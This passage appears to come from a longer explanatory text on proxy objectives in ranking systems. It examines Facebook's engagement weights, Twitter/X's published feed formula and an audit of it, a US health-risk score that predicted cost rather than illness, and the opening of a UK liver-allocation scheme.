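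Angry reactions were also a tiny part of the total. A 2020 document gives 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. The weight could matter only because angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts, which averages would not have shown.

One of the company's safeguards also failed. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which kept them at the top even after halving. The halving rule would have looked sensible to anyone who read it without knowing how large the scores could get.

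### Facebook's account

Facebook told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. A spokeswoman said that the change was based on a significant amount of research, and that the company had tested three versions of different strengths on some users before the launch. The stated aim was to favour conversations between friends and family. According to one internal account, the change made posts from close connections more meaningful to people and more trustworthy.

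There is no reason to doubt that the tests took place, but they could easily have missed the main problem. A short test can measure how people respond to existing posts, but not what publishers and political parties will write after months of learning what the new formula rewards.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects that press headlines about five points for anger suggest an intention Facebook didn't have, since the company gave the same extra weight to all five new reactions, including "love". This helps explain why Facebook chose that weight, but not why it kept it after 2019.

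Facebook also denied that the change had divided society. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. This doesn't contradict the data scientists' finding that the formula spread bad posts more widely, which can be true even if those posts changed few people's politics.

### The 2020 election experiments

The best evidence for Stone's position comes from experiments that outside academics and Meta researchers ran during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, describes one of them. The researchers recruited adult volunteers through invitations on Facebook and Instagram, around 40,000 according to the news agency report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). From 24 September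 to 23 December, they gave a random group a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. People also saw more political content, but their views on political issues, feelings about the other party and knowledge of politics didn't change significantly.

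These results count against the idea that ranking alone makes people more hostile within a few months. They also show that a feed without an algorithm isn't automatically healthier. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Facebook's usual ranking pushed down sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, and that the chronological feed removed both this protection and the rewards for engagement.

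Two companion experiments reached similar conclusions about attitudes. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which comes closer to testing what Facebook's staff had complained about. Users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but polarization didn't measurably change. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude.

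None of these experiments tested the 2018 formula. By the autumn of 2020, Facebook had already cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero or was about to, and it had weakened the boost for reshared posts about politics and health. The volunteers were also unusual. In the reshares experiment, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. Changing one person's feed also doesn't change what their friends, newspapers and political parties post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the chronological experiment couldn't capture how ranking changes what people choose to post. The Polish party's shift to negative posts, if it happened, is an example of this effect, and both groups in the experiment would have seen the results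 of any such shift.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) dispute the comparison group used by Guess and colleagues. They point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, and that Guess and colleagues didn't report them. For part of the study, the comparison group's feed was therefore ranked to limit misinformation more than usual. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

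Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the study, then without them the algorithmic feed would have had only about 22% less (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78). The drop began on 3 November, almost halfway through the study, so the right correction is probably smaller. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues accept that other events around the election may have affected their estimate.

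The journal's editors took the criticism seriously enough to publish an editorial about it, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The criticism mainly weakens the finding that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, although an unusually calm comparison feed would also make any polarizing effect of the normal feed harder to detect.

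### What the courts have found

Lawsuits over child safety have since made more of Meta's records public. These records mostly concern Instagram and features such as notifications and recommendations, not the 2018 weights, but they are relevant to what the company knew about optimising for engagement.

On 29 June 2026, a federal judge denied Meta's motion for summary judgment in a case brought by 29 states. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Meta must maintain or increase its users and their engagement to keep its revenue. It cites, among other evidence, a remark that "the whole News Feed system is aimed at engagement". The order decides only that there is enough evidence for a trial, and Meta disputes that its platforms are addictive or that it designed them to be.

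In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* of 6 August 2026, issued after a full trial, the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico found that Meta designed features to maximise engagement and time spent, particularly among teenagers. The judge also found that Meta's software recommended vulnerable children's accounts to adult predators when it predicted that this would lead to engagement. Meta had evidence of this from its own tests. A June 2019 document recorded that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The system was apparently doing what its designers had asked, which was to find accounts that users would engage with.

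The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, on top of the jury's $375 million penalty. He refused to make the company redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal, according to Education Week (2026). In Los Angeles, a separate jury held Meta and Google liable for designing platforms harmful to young people. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge there upheld the verdict in June, and that jurors had been told to judge the platforms' design and ignore their content.

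### A mistaken measure or a convenient one

One explanation of MSI is that Facebook wanted better contact between friends and chose a poor measure of it. Another is that the measure suited Facebook, which got more comments and daily visits while its users and the wider public were worse off. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the company learns of a problem. If the measure was just a mistake, Facebook should have been willing to change it even if that reduced engagement.

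Facebook acted fastest when the formula hurt the company's own metrics. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook each day on Android phones. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it would mix MSI with more video. It took much longer to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, doing so more than a year after this was first proposed.

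Yet the angry weight fits the first explanation fairly well. Removing it had no recorded effect on activity, so Facebook seems to have gained nothing by keeping it. Executives may have feared a drop in activity that didn't happen, or they may not have wanted to defend a judgement about which emotions were good. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together and hadn't understood how the change might backfire.

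The meaningful social interactions (MSI) formula boosted posts that were predicted to generate long chains of reshares and comments. Researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed this boost for political and health posts after tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed removing it more widely. She reported Zuckerberg's answer in a memo that April: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

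Zuckerberg was therefore judging a fix to the MSI formula by whether it lowered MSI. If quarrels earn a lot of points, any change that reduces quarrelling will look like a loss on that test, even if users much prefer the result.

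## Twitter's published ranking formula and what an audit found

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, which renamed itself X that July, released much of the code behind its recommended feed and, separately, the weights it gave to likes, replies and other responses. Facebook's weights had become public through leaked documents, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. A few weeks before the release, academic researchers had collected the feeds of 806 Twitter users and asked them about each tweet. Anyone can therefore compare the objective Twitter set with the tweets these users saw and what they said about them.

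### A weighted sum of ten predictions

Like Facebook's, Twitter's software scored each post by predicting how the viewer would respond, in this case in ten ways. These included liking the tweet, retweeting it (passing it on to one's own followers), replying, watching an embedded video and reporting it to Twitter. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results:

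score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*p*₁₀

Here *p*₁ is the predicted chance of the first response and *w*₁ is its weight.

Accounts of the weights differ because Twitter revised the file soon after publishing it. A reply was originally worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In the revised file, the weight for a reply fell to 13.5 and the weight for a retweet stayed at 1, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weight for a report as roughly −369.

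The table below applies the revised weights, as they stood in April 2023, to two invented tweets. One thanks the staff of a local library, and the other says people who keep dogs in flats are selfish, after which its author argues in the replies. The predicted chances of each response are also invented, and the table covers six of the ten responses.

| Response | Weight | Library: chance | Library: score | Dogs: chance | Dogs: score |
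|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 | 0.5% | 0.060 | 1% | 0.120 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| Total | | | 0.344 | | 1.356 |

The tweet about dogs scores about four times as much, although the viewer is only one-fifth as likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from the two kinds of reply, and the formula doesn't distinguish friendly replies from furious ones. Facebook's points for comments had the same flaw. With the original weight of 27 for a reply, the gap would have been slightly wider.

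The −369 penalty for reports has little effect here because people rarely report tweets. The two tweets would tie only if the chance of a report on the second rose to about 0.29%, or one viewer in 340, fifteen times the figure in the table. Someone who saw the penalty without knowing how rare reports are could easily think that the formula gave strong protection against abuse.

### What Twitter left out

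Outsiders could read the formula but couldn't run it, because its probabilities came from machine-learned models that Twitter hadn't released. Narayanan explains that Twitter couldn't release these models or the data behind them without violating its users' privacy. As a result, nobody outside the company could work out why a particular tweet had appeared in someone's feed. Twitter did release code for training such models, but he argues that the data matters much more. Two models with different designs will usually behave alike if they are trained on the same data, because they learn the same patterns from it.

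Twitter also withheld most of the training code for the models that detect rule-breaking tweets, because it worried people would use the code to evade detection. This was a large gap, because platforms often rank borderline posts lower without telling anyone.

The weights were only a snapshot, since Twitter could set each one anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 without releasing new code. The main code didn't include them. Its listed values were placeholders of zero, as ernests points out in *Engagement Weight Calculator*.

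In terms of the four levels of understanding, outsiders knew the objective as it stood in April 2023 and the general procedure, but they couldn't see the learned parameters. Twitter had the parameters, though its engineers probably couldn't say what most of them did. The company's main advantage was that it could test the consequences. The code showed, for example, that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but the effect on how many people saw them depended on which other tweets were competing and how users responded. Only Twitter could measure that effect with an experiment.

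### The audit

Smitha Milli and five colleagues measured some of the consequences from outside the company in their audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. In February 2023, they recruited US adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

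Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and hid the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they thought a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

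The researchers compared the answers for the two feeds:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
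| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much tweets ordinarily differ from one another. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations in anger would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the other feed. A gap of 0.24 in partisanship would make it more partisan than about 59%. These differences are moderate, but users encountered them within the first ten tweets.

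The team expected the ranked feed to make users happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back, and pleasant feelings seemed likely to do that. Users did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The comparison helps rule out the explanation that people see angry tweets because they choose to follow angry accounts. The newest-first feed came from accounts the same people had chosen, and it was calmer. Readers might also misjudge an author's anger, so the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions and got broadly similar results.

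The audit compares two whole feeds, so it can't show which weight produced which effect. The researchers collected the tweets in February, several weeks before Twitter published its weights, and the company may have been using different values then. The audit is therefore evidence about Twitter's engagement-based ranking in general, but not about individual weights such as the 13.5 or the 75.

### What people do and what they say they want

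Economists distinguish between *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, and *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences, so it treats a reply to a tweet as a sign that the person wants more like it. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent longer on the site with the ranked feed, so by that standard the feed worked.

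Judged by users' stated preferences, Twitter's ranking formula worked only slightly better than showing the newest tweets. For political tweets it did worse, and users preferred the ones they would have seen without it. The proxy seems to have failed on politics, where people often respond to what they dislike.

Surveys may be no more reliable than behaviour, because people might tell a researcher that they want calm and civil politics when this sounds better, then seek out arguments. The audit can't rule this out, but participants also reported feeling angrier after reading the tweets from the ranked feed. A defender of the feed would have to argue that they wanted to feel angry and didn't want to say so. That could be true of some people, but it is a lot to assume about most of them.

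### Ranking by stated preferences

The researchers also tried an obvious remedy in an exploratory analysis they hadn't preregistered. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets a participant had rated a score of 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. They then made a new feed from each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

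Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But Milli and colleagues found that the drop in partisan tweets came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

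A stated preference is therefore a proxy too. It measures what one reader wants, and that reader may be content with a feed in which only their opponents are insulted. If the true goal includes helping people on opposite sides understand each other, asking each person separately what they want to see may not achieve it.

The result may partly reflect the small pool of about twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had selected. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side, but there were few tweets to choose from. The researchers also tried a version that broke ties by favouring tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more of their own side. It suggests a designer could keep users' wishes as the main measure and add a second measure for harm to others. However, somebody would have to choose that second measure,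 and Facebook had been reluctant to make that kind of judgement about angry reactions.

Platforms rarely have enough stated preferences to rank by. Most users never fill in a survey or press a "not interested" button, but every user produces clicks. Companies therefore have a practical reason to keep ranking by engagement, apart from any money it makes them.

### Whether the effects last

The audit recorded how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and those feelings may fade. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in hostility between parties after three months with a chronological feed.

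The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which is tiring and isn't how people normally read a feed.

Other limitations could make the true effect larger than the audit suggests. The newest-first feed didn't show what Twitter would have been like without the algorithm. As in the Facebook experiments, both feeds would contain any angrier posts that people had learned to write for the algorithm. Over the years, the algorithm had probably also influenced which accounts people followed.

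A later experiment on nearly 5,000 X users, by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, did find a lasting effect (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). Turning on the algorithmic "For You" feed shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from conservatives and activists, and ranked traditional news outlets lower.

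An experiment that only turns an algorithm off may find nothing if the algorithm's effect persists afterward. The researchers in the 2020 study took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it, so their null result doesn't show that it had never influenced them. Twitter and Facebook also had different users and formulas, which may explain the different results just as well.

None of the weights published in 2023 refers to conservatives or news outlets. The shift could be a by-product of ranking for engagement, if activists provoke more responses than newspapers do, and that would be specification gaming. X could also have favoured some accounts deliberately, which would not be. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes that critics have accused Elon Musk, X's owner, of increasing his own reach and that of accounts close to his views. The experiment measured the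 effect of the whole feed, so it can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

The pattern of outrage seems to have continued. A Stanford-led study, announced in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), concluded that X's algorithm treats outrage as a sign of interest and fills people's feeds accordingly.

### A transformer replaces the hand-made features

In January 2026, X released the code of a new ranking system. The older one relied on *features*, numbers that engineers chose to calculate because they seemed useful, such as how often a user had liked a particular author's posts. The new one is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from its sister company's Grok model. It takes a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared, and learns which parts of that record matter.

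X (2026) states in the documentation for a second release, dated 15 May, that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The objective kept the same form. The transformer predicts the chance of each of 15 responses, including blocking or muting the author, and the software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds the results.

X presents the change as a simplification, and the shorter program is probably simpler to maintain. But its decisions are harder to explain. A feature has a name and a definition, so an engineer can ask whether it belongs in the system and remove it if it doesn't, whereas a transformer spreads the same work over a huge number of parameters that mean nothing individually. The transformer is easier to reason about in one respect, because a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch.

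The documentation also left out the values of the weights, which outsiders had been able to see in 2023. They could now tell that a reply counted in a post's favour and a report counted against it, but not by how much. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who described the January code as "redacted" and complained of a pretence of transparency. The May release did include a small trained model that anyone could run, but it has only two layers, and there's no reason to expect its predictions to match those of the full system.

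### The weights of August 2026

On 13 August 2026, X published its working weights and the code it uses to train the transformer. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says outside researchers had already trained and run the scoring system independently. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the company still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules.

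People misread the weights almost at once. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, and describes the spread of a claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply predicted chances, not the number of likes or reports, and that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose the chance of a like is 5% and the chance of a report is 0.005%. The like then adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012, so the report matters less than half as much. The readers who made this mistake had the right formula and weights but didn't know how common each response was.

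The new weights also help to check a claim by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that he confirmed the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote, "This is no longer true." The weights for a like and a repost (the new name for a retweet) are the same as in April 2023. The weight for a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5, which is still ten times the weight for a like.

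If we count only likes, reposts, replies and reports, the invented tweet about dogs scores 3.6 times as much as the invented tweet about the library under the 2023 weights, and 1.9 times as much under the 2026 weights. X seems to have reduced the advantage of provoking replies but not removed it.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, describes an exception for people who follow each other, a bonus that raises the weight of a reply to their original posts from 5 to 20. With that weight, the tweet about dogs scores 4.6 times as much as the one about the library, a wider gap than in 2023. X presumably wants friends to talk to each other, as Facebook did in 2018. But the bonus is largest for the friend's posts that the viewer is most likely to answer, and people also answer posts that annoy them.

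After adding up a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, with a minimum of 25%. These rules limit how much of a feed one author can fill, but an angry post keeps its advantage over a calm one when both get the same adjustments.

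X now also gives weight to how long someone is likely to look at a post. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the fact that the formula did not appear to predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. He argued that optimising for such passive responses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it. (The 2023 formula did count staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli and colleagues.) The 2026 weight is small, at 0.004 for each predicted second, but the two invented tweets are only 0.08 apart under the 2026 weights. If the software adds the seconds without rescaling them, another 20 seconds of predicted viewing would close the gap.

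## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals rank patients much as Facebook and X rank posts. Software predicts a number for each patient, and those at the top of the list get extra help from "high-risk care management" programmes. These offer people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses, home visits and quick appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at Berkeley, told a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conference in 2020 that the programmes aim to treat problems while they are still small and to save the money that large ones would cost.

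Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used health-risk scores. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. Hospitals used the score to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Machine learning researchers call the outcome a model learns to predict its *label*. The developer openly used cost as the label, which was the usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

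### What the hospital's records showed

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. All had health insurance. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

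Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need fairly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

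The researchers didn't measure how many patients got worse because they missed out on the programme. Brookings, a think tank, describes the result as "unmeasured harm".

### How accurate predictions understated illness

The score used the previous year's insurance claims, which recorded each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It didn't use race. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

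Health care spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. The average difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

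Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they were sicker. Comparing only these averages would not have revealed that the hospital was spending too little on Black patients.

Take two invented patients, Carol and Ruth, who have the same four chronic conditions. Carol lives near a clinic, and her care cost $10,000 last year. Ruth has to take two buses and lose a day's pay to see a doctor, so her care cost $8,000. Suppose the score is a simple formula:

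predicted cost = $1,000 × number of conditions + 0.6 × last year's spending

Carol's predicted cost is $10,000 and Ruth's is $8,800. If the hospital picks everyone above $9,500, it picks Carol and leaves out Ruth, even though both predictions may be exactly right. With the same past spending, Ruth would need a fifth condition to qualify, which would raise her score to $9,800. If Black patients are more often in Ruth's position than white patients, the formula will favour white patients without using race.

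### How many Black patients the score left out

Black patients made up 17.7% of the people whom the score automatically selected. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would have been 46.5% without the bias. They calculated this by replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The paper's abstract describes these figures as the percentage of Black patients receiving help, but they are the percentage of selected patients who are Black.

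No hospital could have made those swaps at the time, because they rely on how ill people turned out to be. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different score could have achieved. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. All three used the same method and left out race. The table shows what each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

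| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This rise is smaller but more realistic than the one from 17.7% to 46.5%.

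A hospital that only wanted to save money would have done better to use avoidable costs as its label instead of total cost, and that label would also have selected more Black patients. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on routine care. Obermeyer gave the FTC conference the example of a diabetic patient's insulin, which is money well spent, and a toe amputation that the insulin might have prevented. Total cost counts both. A hospital could still defend the cost label on the grounds that it wanted to save money as well as help the sick, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable on its face.

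Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

### Changing the label

The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

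The two teams then built a new version together. They kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. (Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives 86%, which doesn't match those two counts.) The researchers took no payment, and in 2019 they hoped the company would add the improvement to a later version. The following year, Obermeyer told the FTC conference that the company had been "incredibly responsive" and had worked with the researchers to patch the software.

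This is good evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because the teams changed nothing else. The 84% figure may overstate the improvement, though, since the teams measured success by counting chronic conditions, and health was part of what they had trained the model to predict.

Recorded illness is also a proxy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out that people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, and that Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients in similar health. In its example, a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A score that predicts diagnosed conditions could therefore still underestimate the risk for some Black patients, and a test that counts diagnosed conditions would miss part of the error.

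### Reading the weights and checking the patients

The formula for Carol and Ruth has two weights, $1,000 for each condition and 0.6 for past spending. Both look sensible and may be correct for predicting cost, and neither refers to race. A reader could see a problem only if they knew that equally ill people can have very different medical bills, and anyone who knew that could have objected to using cost as the label without seeing the weights.

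The researchers found the problem without reading any weights, by comparing how ill patients with the same score were. Obermeyer told the FTC conference that outsiders with basic data could run such a test without interpreting the algorithm or learning the company's trade secrets. Knowing the objective did help, because it let Obermeyer and colleagues trace the gap in illness to the label. Outside researchers usually have to guess what the label is.

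The developer, the hospitals that bought the score and the doctors who used it had all missed the problem. People can have access to an objective for years without asking what it is. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, illustrates one way such a problem can be missed. A hospital employee asks the head of a team what its score predicts and is told "risk". The employee has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that this means cost.

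The guide calls this kind of error *label choice bias*, a mismatch between the outcome a model should predict and the biased proxy it predicts instead. Automated checks tend to miss it because they compare predictions with the label. A hospital that checked this score against cost would have found that it worked well for both races. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that ethics and compliance teams may not have known enough about fairness metrics to audit the score. Even with that knowledge, someone would first have had to decide to test the score against health instead of cost.

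*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that when cost is the only label available, leaving out some inputs can make a score both more accurate about health and fairer. It trained simple and complex models to predict future costs, then checked whether they identified people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The playbook's claim that a model with a biased label will be biased whatever inputs it uses therefore seems too strong. In the invented example, a formula that ignored last year's spending would give Carol and Ruth the same score. Reading the weights could help a designer decide which inputs to drop, but only after realising that cost was the wrong target.

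The fault doesn't depend on a complicated model, since the formula for Carol and Ruth has it too. It also doesn't seem limited to one hospital. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found that models trained on a nationally representative survey inherited a similar bias, and that fairly simple corrections reduced it significantly.

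*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric called AEquity for finding such bias in health-care datasets before anyone deploys a model. The metric uses learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it gets more data. Even so, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026), a systematic review, notes that people using biased algorithms often don't know about the bias.

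### Whether a fixed score optimises anything

One could object that this score doesn't belong with circling boats and social media feeds, because it just calculates a number from last year's claims. It doesn't try out strategies, and the same claims would always produce the same number.

The optimisation happens in two other places. The first is training, which makes the model's errors as small as possible. If patient *i* costs *yᵢ* and the model predicts *ŷᵢ*, training typically minimises the sum of (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² over all patients. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, Obermeyer locates the fault in this objective function, and *No computation without representation* (2020) also calls the function mis-specified.

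The second is selection, in which a hospital with room for *k* patients takes the *k* highest scores. No other group of that size has a higher total predicted cost, so the hospital is maximising the proxy, even if its staff think they are just reading down a list. Facebook and X choose posts in the same way, so if their feeds count as optimisers, this score should too.

More data or a better model would have predicted cost more accurately without fixing the score, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have put Ruth below Carol. Choosing fewer people from the top of the list would have relied on the same flawed ranking. Selecting only the highest scorers on an imperfect measure can also backfire for purely statistical reasons.

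Publishers and political parties changed their posts to suit Facebook's formula, but there is no sign that patients changed their behaviour to suit the health-risk score. Cost was already a biased measure of need before any hospital used it to choose patients, so Goodhart's law doesn't describe this case very well.

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that the score perpetuated a cycle of inadequate care. Patients with low scores would get less help, generate lower bills and score low again the next year. This is plausible, but Obermeyer and colleagues didn't test it over several years, and their checks ruled out a large effect of the programme on patients' measured health within a single year. The bias they found doesn't depend on such a cycle, because it appears the first time a hospital sorts its patients by predicted cost.

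## A published liver-transplant score that ranked young patients low

The United Kingdom ranks people who need a liver much as American hospitals rank people who need extra care. A low rank can do more harm for liver patients, because there are fewer livers than people who need them. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. Until then, it offered each liver to a local transplant centre, which chose a patient mainly by need. Now a computer ranks patients from all seven UK centres by their Transplant Benefit Score, an estimate of how much longer each would live with that liver than without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

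The service publishes the score's coefficients and makes no profit from it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing the number of people who die waiting. These aims can conflict, and much of the dispute over the score is about which matters more.

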